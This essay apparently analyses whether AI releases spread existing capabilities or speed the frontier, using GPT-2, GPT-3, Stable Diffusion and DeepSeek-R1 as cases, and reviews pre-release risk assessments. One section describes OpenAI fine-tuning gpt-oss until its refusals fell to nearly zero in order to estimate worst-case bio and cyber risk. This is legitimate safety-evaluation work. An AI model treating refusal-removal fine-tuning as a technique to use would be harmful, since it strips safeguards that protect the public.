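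The last step of the staged release also added little capability. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version out of 10. According to OpenAI, the average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model.

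OpenAI also watched online forums for misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing but no sign that they had written any code for it, and most of them seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that well-resourced groups are much harder to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to produce consistent extremist propaganda, but getting convincing messages out of the model still took a lot of human supervision. The lack of visible harm may mean only that GPT-2 was not yet useful enough to criminals, so it is a poor guide to the effects of stronger models.

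There is no sign that releasing GPT-2's full weights accelerated anything. NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters by August, and by November other developers had released models larger than OpenAI's. All of them could work from the design in OpenAI's February paper, which may have mattered more than the weights. NVIDIA's training code, Megatron-LM, grew out of its work on GPT-2-style models and later helped several groups imitate GPT-3.

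### GPT-3: imitation without weights

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI described it in a paper in May 2020 and opened an API in June, but kept the weights private. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, traces how eight similar models followed. Cottier also counts the spread of code, datasets and research ideas as diffusion, and treats faster progress at the frontier as a possible effect of diffusion.

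DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish its results for another year. Meta was the first group to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, releasing OPT-175B in May 2022. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 across 14 benchmarks, and Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. Later that year the BigScience research collaboration published BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download. People who needed the weights of a model like GPT-3 therefore waited about two years, whereas open models in 2026 trail closed ones by a few months.

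Cottier estimated what each model cost. The figures in brackets are 90% ranges.

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5 to 33) | $1.7 million (1.5 to 2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million (15 to 130) | $6 million (4 to 10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the fall in cost came from better hardware, since the chips Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. The price of computing was still the largest obstacle for imitators, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped imitators up the most, then donated computing, then free software for large-scale training. For example, the cloud company CoreWeave donated computing to EleutherAI, an independent research group, which used it to train a 20-billion-parameter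 model.

Details in OpenAI's paper helped too. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saves an imitator about 8% of the computing cost. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, probably because Meta had more engineers and money.

Google and DeepMind needed none of this help, because they already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Cottier, they lacked the insight that larger language models would be so useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. He estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, it would have taken another six months (90% range 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to discover either. He also guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work by six months, with the same range. A DeepMind researcher told him that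 colleagues had already begun scaling up language models, but that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push.

Gopher was the first model to surpass GPT-3, so speeding up DeepMind could also have advanced the frontier. Cottier's central estimate is that without the speedup, Gopher would have arrived in about June 2021 instead of December 2020. The frontier moved forward by the full six months only if nobody else, including OpenAI, would have reached Gopher's level in between.

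Cottier estimates that GPT-3 appeared about 11 months before researchers would have expected a model of its size. This acceleration came from OpenAI's decision to build GPT-3 rather than its decision to publish. It would have happened even if OpenAI had never told anyone about the model, because the capability existed as soon as training finished.

The API, meanwhile, spread GPT-3's abilities to customers. AI21 Labs opened a service with a comparable model, Jurassic-1, in August 2021. If AI21 would have done so without GPT-3's example, the API gave OpenAI's accepted customers the capability about 14 months sooner. If GPT-3 prompted AI21 to build its model, the API gave them an even longer head start. Public weights later made such models cheaper to use. Generating 150 million words cost about $240 in computing with BLOOM, compared with $4,000 through OpenAI's API, though setting up BLOOM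 could take a very able computer science graduate three months.

OpenAI's release of GPT-3 therefore had a large effect on access and probably a sizeable one on the frontier. Fourteen months of earlier access for some customers and up to six months of faster progress measure different things, so comparing their lengths doesn't show which effect was larger. The six-month estimate is also much less certain. Cottier consulted about 30 experts, but warns that his estimates often span a factor of ten and that many of his conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence.

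### Stable Diffusion: access with measurable harm

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into realistic pictures. OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list and blocked requests for sexual and violent images. In August another company, Stability AI, launched Stable Diffusion, a model with broadly similar abilities that could run on a good home graphics card. Stability planned to offer it as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the launch, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The leak brought public access forward only slightly, since Stability was going to publish them anyway.

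Anyone who wanted ordinary illustrations could use DALL-E 2 or a similar service once they had an account. People who wanted to modify the model or make images that those services refused needed the weights, and without Stable Diffusion they would have had to wait for another release. The wait would probably have been no more than a year or so, because another well-funded group could have used the same published method and public collection of captioned pictures that Stability used. Nobody has estimated this delay carefully.

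Researchers and hobbyists soon built on Stable Diffusion's weights. In August 2022 a team at Google presented DreamBooth, which teaches an image model to depict a particular person or object from a few photographs. Google kept the model it used private, but volunteers had the method working on Stable Diffusion within weeks. ControlNet, which Stanford researchers published in February 2023, lets users set a picture's composition with a sketch or a stick figure. It attaches a trainable copy of part of the network to the original, so the researchers could not have built it through an ordinary commercial service.

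Offenders used the same freedom to make sexual images of children. The Decoder reported that by mid-2023 they were sharing instructions for doing this with open-source models. By then, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States had noticed a sharp increase in such images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune image models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the children in them again.

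The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, recorded a 380% increase in illegal AI-generated imagery in 2024, according to the Guardian's *AI images of child sexual abuse getting ‘significantly more realistic’, says watchdog* (2025). In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic abuse. That was 14% more than the year before, according to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026). The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

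If these figures all use the same definitions, the Internet Watch Foundation's count of still images fell by about a third in 2025, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Offenders probably didn't make fewer of them. The foundation says its video total depends partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports, and the same is presumably true of still images. The counts show that a serious harm exists and has grown, but they don't measure how much material offenders produce.

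The material has also spread beyond hidden sites. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* covers 74 reports between April and September 2024, of which 73 concerned the ordinary web.

None of these counts is broken down by the model that made the images. The IWF notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, so they probably contributed more to the increase in videos than Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022. The link to Stable Diffusion is stronger for the early still images, because closed services refused such requests and offenders wanted models they could modify and run in private. Another developer's weights would also have worked for them, so Stability's release added only the harm done before such weights would have appeared.

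Stability filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2, which it released in November 2022, but people who had downloaded the first version could keep using and modifying it.

The evidence that Stable Diffusion sped up the frontier is much weaker. Its central method, which generates a compressed version of a picture and then expands it, had been public since December 2021, so leading developers could adopt it without the weights. ControlNet is a stronger example, because outsiders used the weights to build it and gave users more precise control over composition. That would count as acceleration if no closed developer already had something as good, but only for one narrow ability. The harm to children did not require any advance in the frontier.

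### DeepSeek-R1: a published recipe

OpenAI's o1-preview already had R1's central ability and was about four months old when DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 outperformed the full version of o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek’s r1*, judged it slightly weaker than o1.

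But OpenAI had revealed little about how it trained o1, while DeepSeek published its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company started with V3-Base, a model it had trained only to predict text, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. It gave this first version, R1-Zero, no examples of how to reason.

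The training algorithm has the model answer each question 16 times and compares the answers with one another. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i:

Advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Leaving aside the reward for format, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once. The usual alternative needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict rewards. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

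R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and several more training stages for R1.

The algorithm came from a 2024 paper, so R1's main contribution was evidence that a simple version of this training worked on a large model. The training was also cheap, costing the equivalent of $294,000 on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Other developers could download that base model for free, but DeepSeek did not publish its training data.

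Researchers quickly adopted R1's method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said others were using the method to improve existing models and extending it beyond mathematics and coding. Neither named a leading closed developer that had learned something it needed from R1. OpenAI had already built o1 and previewed its successor, o3. Anthropic had more to learn, but it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five weeks after R1 and must have started work on it earlier.

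Some American officials suspected that DeepSeek had relied on more than its recipe. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that V3-Base had learned from web pages containing their answers. Tunstall could not rule out distillation, but thought other groups' attempts to replicate R1 showed that the recipe could work without it. Sacks also expected American companies to take steps against distillation. If they did because of R1, its release may have made it harder for later followers to catch up.

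### Who gained from R1

R1 gave many people their first access to a strong reasoning model. Until then, OpenAI had kept o1 for paying customers. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart, according to the Center for AI Safety, and people had downloaded the weights 10.9 million times by September. In DeepSeek's tests, a smaller distilled model with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark.

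A substitute for R1 might have come soon anyway. Alibaba had previewed an open-weight reasoning model in November 2024, and in March 2025 it published the weights of QwQ-32B, which it said performed about as well as R1. If Alibaba would have matched that performance without R1, DeepSeek's release gave users of open weights the capability only about six weeks early. But Alibaba could have learned from R1's paper, so the lead may have been longer.

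### What rivals had already planned

Several companies made announcements in the weeks around R1's release, but records from before 20 January show that some of these were not responses to it.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Did R1 cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | OpenAI and partners announce Stargate, a $500 billion computing project | No, the announcement came a day after R1's weights |
| 23 January | OpenAI says free users will get its o3-mini model | Plausibly |
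| Late January | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to bring some releases forward | Yes, but he doesn't say which |
| 31 January | OpenAI launches o3-mini | No, OpenAI had already planned this date |
| 31 January | Altman says OpenAI needs a different open-source strategy | Probably |
| 31 March | OpenAI announces plans for an open-weight model | Partly |

The clearest case is o3-mini, whose launch R1 does not seem to have hurried. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, it planned to release it around the end of January, as Quartz reported. On 17 January, Altman said the model was final and would launch in a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI finalises 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). OpenAI (2025) released it on schedule on 31 January. The full o3 was supposed to follow shortly afterwards but did not appear until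 April, so R1 does not seem to have hurried it either.

OpenAI may have offered free access to o3-mini in response to R1, since it announced the offer three days after R1's weights came out and had not offered o1 to free users. If so, R1 led a closed developer to spread its own capability more widely.

Altman vaguely promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but said it would mostly continue with its existing research plans, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. Acceleration would require OpenAI to have finished building a model sooner, and there is no public evidence that it did.

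R1 had a more visible effect on OpenAI's attitude to open weights. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported his change of view within two weeks of the release. OpenAI announced its own open-weight model two months later. DeepSeek seemed the obvious reason, and industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that customers' demand for flexible, transparent models had also played a part. OpenAI published the gpt-oss models that August. If R1 led OpenAI to release them sooner, it caused further diffusion well beyond its own users.

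### What happened to investment

Despite the fall in Nvidia's share price, investment in AI did not collapse. Aaron Jacobson, a partner at the venture capital firm NEA, told Fortune (2025) that R1 was a "gut check" on valuations, but probably not an "extinction" moment for firms that had invested billions in DeepSeek's competitors. According to International Intrigue, Microsoft's chief executive defended his spending on chips by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource when it can be used more efficiently. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg promised that his company's next open model would retake the lead.

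Nvidia's revenue kept growing after R1's release, but spending might have grown just as fast without R1. Companies had committed to enormous projects such as Stargate before they could have reacted to it.

### The world without the release

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had kept its GPT-3 paper secret or DeepSeek had sold R1 only as a service. Close timing is a poor guide to whether one release caused another. Without the records from December and mid-January, the 11 days between R1 and o3-mini would look like strong evidence that DeepSeek had forced OpenAI to act. Most decisions inside AI companies leave no public record of this kind, so observers must sometimes miss real responses and mistake coincidences for responses.

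The spread of existing capabilities is easier to measure than acceleration of the frontier. Researchers can count downloads, find copies of a model and ask users what else they could have used. To detect acceleration, they would need to know what the leading developers had already discovered in secret and what they planned to do next. The lack of evidence that DeepSeek-R1 accelerated the frontier is therefore weaker evidence against acceleration than it looks, especially against small effects that build up over years.

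These four releases are also famous partly because people reacted strongly to them. A typical open-weight release attracts much less attention and probably has smaller effects of both kinds. The table gives the most likely answers, with confidence levels in brackets.

| | GPT-2, full weights (November 2019) | GPT-3, paper and API (2020) | Stable Diffusion (August 2022) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) |
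|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the capability already exist? | Yes, since February at the latest (high) | Only inside OpenAI (high) | Yes, in closed services such as DALL-E 2 (high) | Yes, in o1 (high) |
| How soon would a substitute have come? | Students had published one in August (high) | About six months for leading rivals (low); over a year for API customers (moderate) | Within a year or so for people who needed weights (low) | Within weeks or months (low) |
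| Who gained access? | Almost nobody who could not use the copy (moderate) | Customers OpenAI accepted (high) | Anyone with a suitable computer, including people whom closed services refused (high) | Researchers, developers and people who did not pay for o1 (high) |
| Did the frontier move sooner? | Probably not (moderate) | Probably, by up to about six months (low) | Perhaps, for narrow abilities such as control over composition (low) | No clear sign of it (low) |
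| Which effect was larger? | Neither was large (moderate) | Unclear, as both were substantial (low) | Diffusion (high) | Diffusion (moderate) |

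## What do risk assessments measure before a release?

Published risk assessments mostly measure diffusion. Assessors test whether a release would give people a dangerous capability they could not already get, and rarely ask whether it would speed up the development of later capabilities. OpenAI tried to forecast acceleration before it launched GPT-4 in 2023, but it does not seem to have made this a regular part of its assessments. The usual comparison between a new model and what people already have works well for a single release, but it can miss a danger that builds up over many releases.

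### OpenAI's questions about gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, under its Preparedness Framework. This is its policy on severe risks, and it tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices enough help to create a known biological threat.

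The model did not reach High in any category as released, but anyone with the weights could train it further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore also covers whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the "frontier of biological capabilities in open foundation models".

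"Frontier" here means the open-weight frontier, so OpenAI was asking about diffusion: would people who need downloadable weights get something new?

In biology, the question of whether a retrained gpt-oss could reach High was also about diffusion. OpenAI already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it had launched a few weeks earlier, as High in that field, so a retrained gpt-oss at the same level would have spread an existing ability. In cybersecurity, existing frontier models were well below High, so a retrained gpt-oss that reached that level would probably have been the first model to do so.

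### Training a model to be dangerous

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI imitated an attacker. The researchers assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training software, so the simulated attacker was better equipped than most real ones.

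The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for answering harmful requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero. For biology, they trained it to answer difficult questions while using a web browser. They also had o3, another OpenAI model, put mistakes into laboratory instructions, and gpt-oss had to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

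They compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High. In biology they also compared it with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
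| Specialist know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published lab protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Worse | Significantly better than all three |
| Professional hacking challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The retrained model beat human experts on the long questions about biological threats, but could not match them at correcting lab protocols. The extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity, because most of the failures had little to do with hacking. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make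 that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company also decided that the release would not significantly advance the open-weight frontier in biology, because at least one existing open model scored close to gpt-oss on most tests.

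OpenAI had the method reviewed by outsiders, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The comparison with open-weight models gave gpt-oss an advantage, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and gave it a browser. So when an unmodified rival did about as well, that was good evidence that the release added little.

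The tests are weaker evidence about the worst an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data and used simple tools. An attacker might also train the model on the kind of biology documents that OpenAI filtered out. This might not help much, because OpenAI's o4-mini, a similar model trained without this reduction in biology material, did no better on biology tests.

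The baseline also changed during OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out. By then SecureBio had finished its own tests, in which the retrained gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser. The same model would probably have looked like a slightly bigger advance if OpenAI had finished its assessment a few weeks earlier.

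### The acceleration forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023) has a section on "acceleration risk", which the company defined to include earlier arrival of AI capabilities, racing that lowers safety standards, and the spread of bad norms among developers.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity and commercial terms of GPT-4's launch would affect measurable signs of acceleration risk. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3.

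The company had spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch, partly because of this concern, but it did not wait the additional six months. It also doubted that a quiet launch would achieve much for a model with striking new abilities that the public can easily try.

A separate analysis found that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come from greater demand for competing products in other countries. That demand could help foreign developers catch up without advancing the frontier.

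OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental and promised to work on better estimates. It published only the direction of the forecasters' predictions, not how many months of acceleration they expected. Nobody can check the predictions about a later or quieter launch, since neither happened. The forecasts are still a useful example of how to ask about acceleration, because OpenAI compared different ways of releasing the same model and asked what other developers would do.

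Later assessments seem to no longer cover acceleration. The scorecard in OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-4.5 system card* has four categories: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. They all concern what the model can do or help people do. The gpt-oss model card has no section on acceleration either.

In the gpt-oss assessment, the category closest to measuring an advance in the frontier was AI self-improvement, because a model that is good at AI research could help build its successors. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this category, because the model was far from the High threshold and they thought further training was unlikely to change that. Even a High score would not have shown that the release sped up AI progress, since the leading developers might already have been using better models for their research.

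Some of the change makes sense, because GPT-4 was at the frontier and rivals had much to learn from it and good reason to respond. By contrast, gpt-oss was weaker than OpenAI's own o3, so a large effect on the leaders was less likely. But a trailing model could still influence them indirectly, and tests of biology and hacking don't measure that.

### Marginal risk in six steps

A language model may explain how a dangerous virus spreads, but so may a library book. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a six-step method for assessing misuse around marginal risk, which leaves out whatever people could already do without the model. They applied it to two examples, with different results:

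| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the threat and who poses it | Lone hackers, small groups or governments look for weaknesses to attack | Individuals and online groups target public figures or people they know |
| 2. Establish the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
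| 3. Identify existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Social media platforms can remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Many real cases; users can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person |
| 5. Consider how defences could adapt | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Controlling models that run on a phone or laptop is impractical, but platforms can remove specialised versions |
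| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will keep misusing models already published |
| Added risk in 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

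The result depends on the baseline chosen in the fourth step. Assessors can compare an open release with a world without the model or one in which its developer sells access through an API. In the second case, they also have to check how well the API's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

The low rating for software flaws is now less well supported. It assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. The evidence in the fourth step is out of date, although GLM-5.3's working attacks on Firefox do not show that attackers now have the advantage. A marginal risk assessment needs repeating whenever models improve substantially.

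The method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits. It also covers only known kinds of misuse, so assessors could complete all six steps without considering whether the release would speed up other developers.

### How governments have used the idea

In a 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA used marginal risk to assess open weights. The report counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if that risk was greater than the risk from similar closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation.

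NTIA compared open-weight models with alternatives because it did not want the models to face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. But it added that releasing another unsafe system is not wise just because unsafe systems already exist.

NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a threshold was crossed. It also warned that proof of a serious danger might come only after the weights were released, because most research covers models that are already public.

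NTIA suggested testing the best closed models to get earlier warning of dangers that open-weight models might later pose. It called the time open-weight models take to catch up the "policymaking runway". Epoch AI estimates this lag at four months on average, which gives a government very little time to recognise a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect. Testing closed models before their public launch would give it longer.

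NTIA's sample assessment separates the two effects. It covers AI increasing the number of people who could make a weapon, and explicitly excludes expert scientists inventing more powerful ones. It measures how much training a person would need, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to buy. For example, if someone with a relevant master's degree could make a weapon with a model's help, using materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government would consider restricting either the model or the materials.

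NTIA's report discusses acceleration only briefly. It notes that restricting the weights of advanced models might stop rival countries from building on them to gain an advantage in AI research. It also warns that restrictions could push investment and talent abroad. It does not estimate the size of either effect.

Two years later, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also discussed marginal risk. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report called for developers to test open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones before release.

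Bengio and colleagues were more cautious about marginal risk than NTIA. They warned that a model's effects after release depend on its setting and are hard to predict, and that small increases in risk could add up even if each seemed acceptable. They also said it was unclear who should be responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm. The developer's assessment of marginal risk also has to cover the modified versions that other people will make.

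### When a rival has already released a comparable model

Many AI companies have safety frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, developers can look only at the risk their own model adds, or they can judge risk against a fixed historical standard, such as the state of the world in 2023, before current AI models existed.

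GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies assessed risk against a baseline that included their competitors' latest models. These companies' frameworks allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor had released a model with similar capabilities and weaker protection. The clauses may have changed since GovAI's analysis, because companies revise their frameworks often. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

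The argument for such a clause is that refusals protect few people when a rival sells an equally capable model that does not refuse. If one company's model refuses to build attacks on software, attackers can use the rival's model, and the refusals still inconvenience security researchers who have legitimate reasons to ask.

The argument depends on the two models being equally useful for the specific task. General scores can mislead. Kimi K3, for example, was close to the frontier overall but far behind at building attacks. An American developer that had removed the safeguards on its own model because Kimi K3 seemed comparable would have given attackers much more help building attacks than they could get from Kimi K3.

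A rival may also add safeguards to a closed model later or withdraw it, and the comparison that justified a release may then no longer hold. A developer that loosened its own API can tighten it again, but one that published weights can't restrict them again.

These clauses can also weaken standards across the industry. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a careless rival, a third can cite both to justify relaxing its own. The least careful developer then sets the standard for everyone, although each company can truthfully say that it added little to the risk.

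Tse and colleagues use the closed frontier differently in their framework for open-weight models. They recommend the most intensive testing, including outside audits, for models that surpass the best closed ones, standard tests for models at the same level, and only lighter checks for those well below it. Z.ai helped write the framework and would benefit from lighter checks on models that trail the frontier.

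This saves effort, but the closed frontier keeps rising. A model that would have matched it in January might be well below it by December and qualify for lighter checks, despite being just as dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with "red lines", fixed limits on dangerous capabilities. If a model crosses one, its developer should suspend the release, even if competitors have similar models.

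They also set those limits lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can assess it with the safeguards in place, while the developer of an open-weight model has to assess what it could do after a well-equipped user modifies it.

### When small increases add up

Suppose five developers each release a model that raises the risk of some harm by 3% compared with the models already available. If each increase builds on the last, the total increase after n releases is:

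Total increase = 1.03ⁿ − 1

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 3% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 3% | 15.9% |

If every developer had promised not to raise the risk by more than 5%, all five would have kept their promise. The total risk would still have risen by about 16%, and after 24 such releases it would have doubled. If the 5% limit had been measured from a baseline fixed before the first release, it would have blocked the second model.

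Real risks may grow more slowly than this. Two models that help the same people with the same task add little more risk than one, and defenders may improve between releases. But a small improvement in a model's capabilities can matter a lot if it removes the last obstacle to an attack.

Measurement error makes gradual growth easy to miss. In the gpt-oss study, some margins of error were several percentage points wide, so a small real increase could easily go undetected. If five releases in a row each had an undetected increase, every developer would report no significant change. Comparing the fifth model with the one that preceded the series would be much more likely to reveal the total increase.

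*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline from before modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Company policies don't consistently state which baseline they use, so one company's "low marginal risk" may mean something quite different from another's.

With a fixed baseline, however, one developer can be blamed for what others have made available. In the example, the fifth developer would far exceed a 5% limit, but the first four had already raised the risk by 12.6%. Withholding the fifth model would prevent only the last 3%, and its legitimate users would lose the benefits.

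Fixed baselines are also harder to apply. GovAI notes that absolute risk, the total amount of risk, is generally harder to measure than marginal risk. A developer can run the same tests on its own model and a rival's, but to estimate the total it also has to know how often people attempt an attack and how well society's defences work.

Several groups therefore recommend tracking both absolute and marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues advise developers of open-weight models to consider both, so that a series of small increases does not gradually add up to the High level. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold. The paper on baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they used.

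The two figures could serve different purposes, because the increase over existing models shows how much risk a developer could prevent by withholding its own, while the total shows how much protection society needs. A government is better placed than a developer to track the total because it can see the whole market. If the total crossed a threshold, the government would not have to restrict the latest model, since NTIA's list of responses also includes controls on dangerous materials and stronger defences in the places an attack would hit.

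### What comparisons with existing models leave out

Testing a new model against older ones helps answer questions about how a release spreads existing capabilities, because the older models are among the substitutes people would otherwise use. The comparison gives only part of the answer, because how soon each group would find a substitute also depends on its money and skills.

The comparison with o3 also makes direct acceleration unlikely, because gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on almost every dangerous-capability test. The one exception was a biology test on which gpt-oss led by a single point, a difference too small to mean much.

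Indirect acceleration is harder to detect from test scores, because other developers can learn much more from one model than from another with identical scores. DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, but only DeepSeek published its training method.

| Assessment | What it compares | Does it cover diffusion? | Does it cover acceleration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Different ways of launching the same model | Yes, through tests for misuse | Yes, with forecasts of how launch decisions would affect it |
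| Kapoor and colleagues (2024) | Open models with closed models and older technology | Yes | No |
| NTIA (2024) | Future open-weight models with existing ones, closed models and other technology | Yes | Briefly, as a possible help to rival countries' research |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | The retrained model with o3 and three open-weight models | Yes | Direct acceleration only |
| Tse and colleagues (2026) | Open-weight models with existing tools and the closed frontier | Yes | Direct acceleration only |

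OpenAI could have made at least a rough estimate of the indirect effects of gpt-oss. The gpt-oss model card describes the architecture in detail but discloses little about the later training beyond the use of techniques similar to o3's. Rival developers could therefore copy the design but learned little about how OpenAI had taught the model to reason, which was probably the more valuable information.

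OpenAI avoided training the models to make their written reasoning look acceptable, partly so that outside researchers could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. It could also have asked those researchers what they expected to discover with the weights, and asked forecasters whether the free models would change competitors' spending or launch dates. The answers would have been uncertain, as they were for GPT-4, but biology and hacking tests can't measure these effects at all.

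## Why are an earlier date and a wider spread judged differently?

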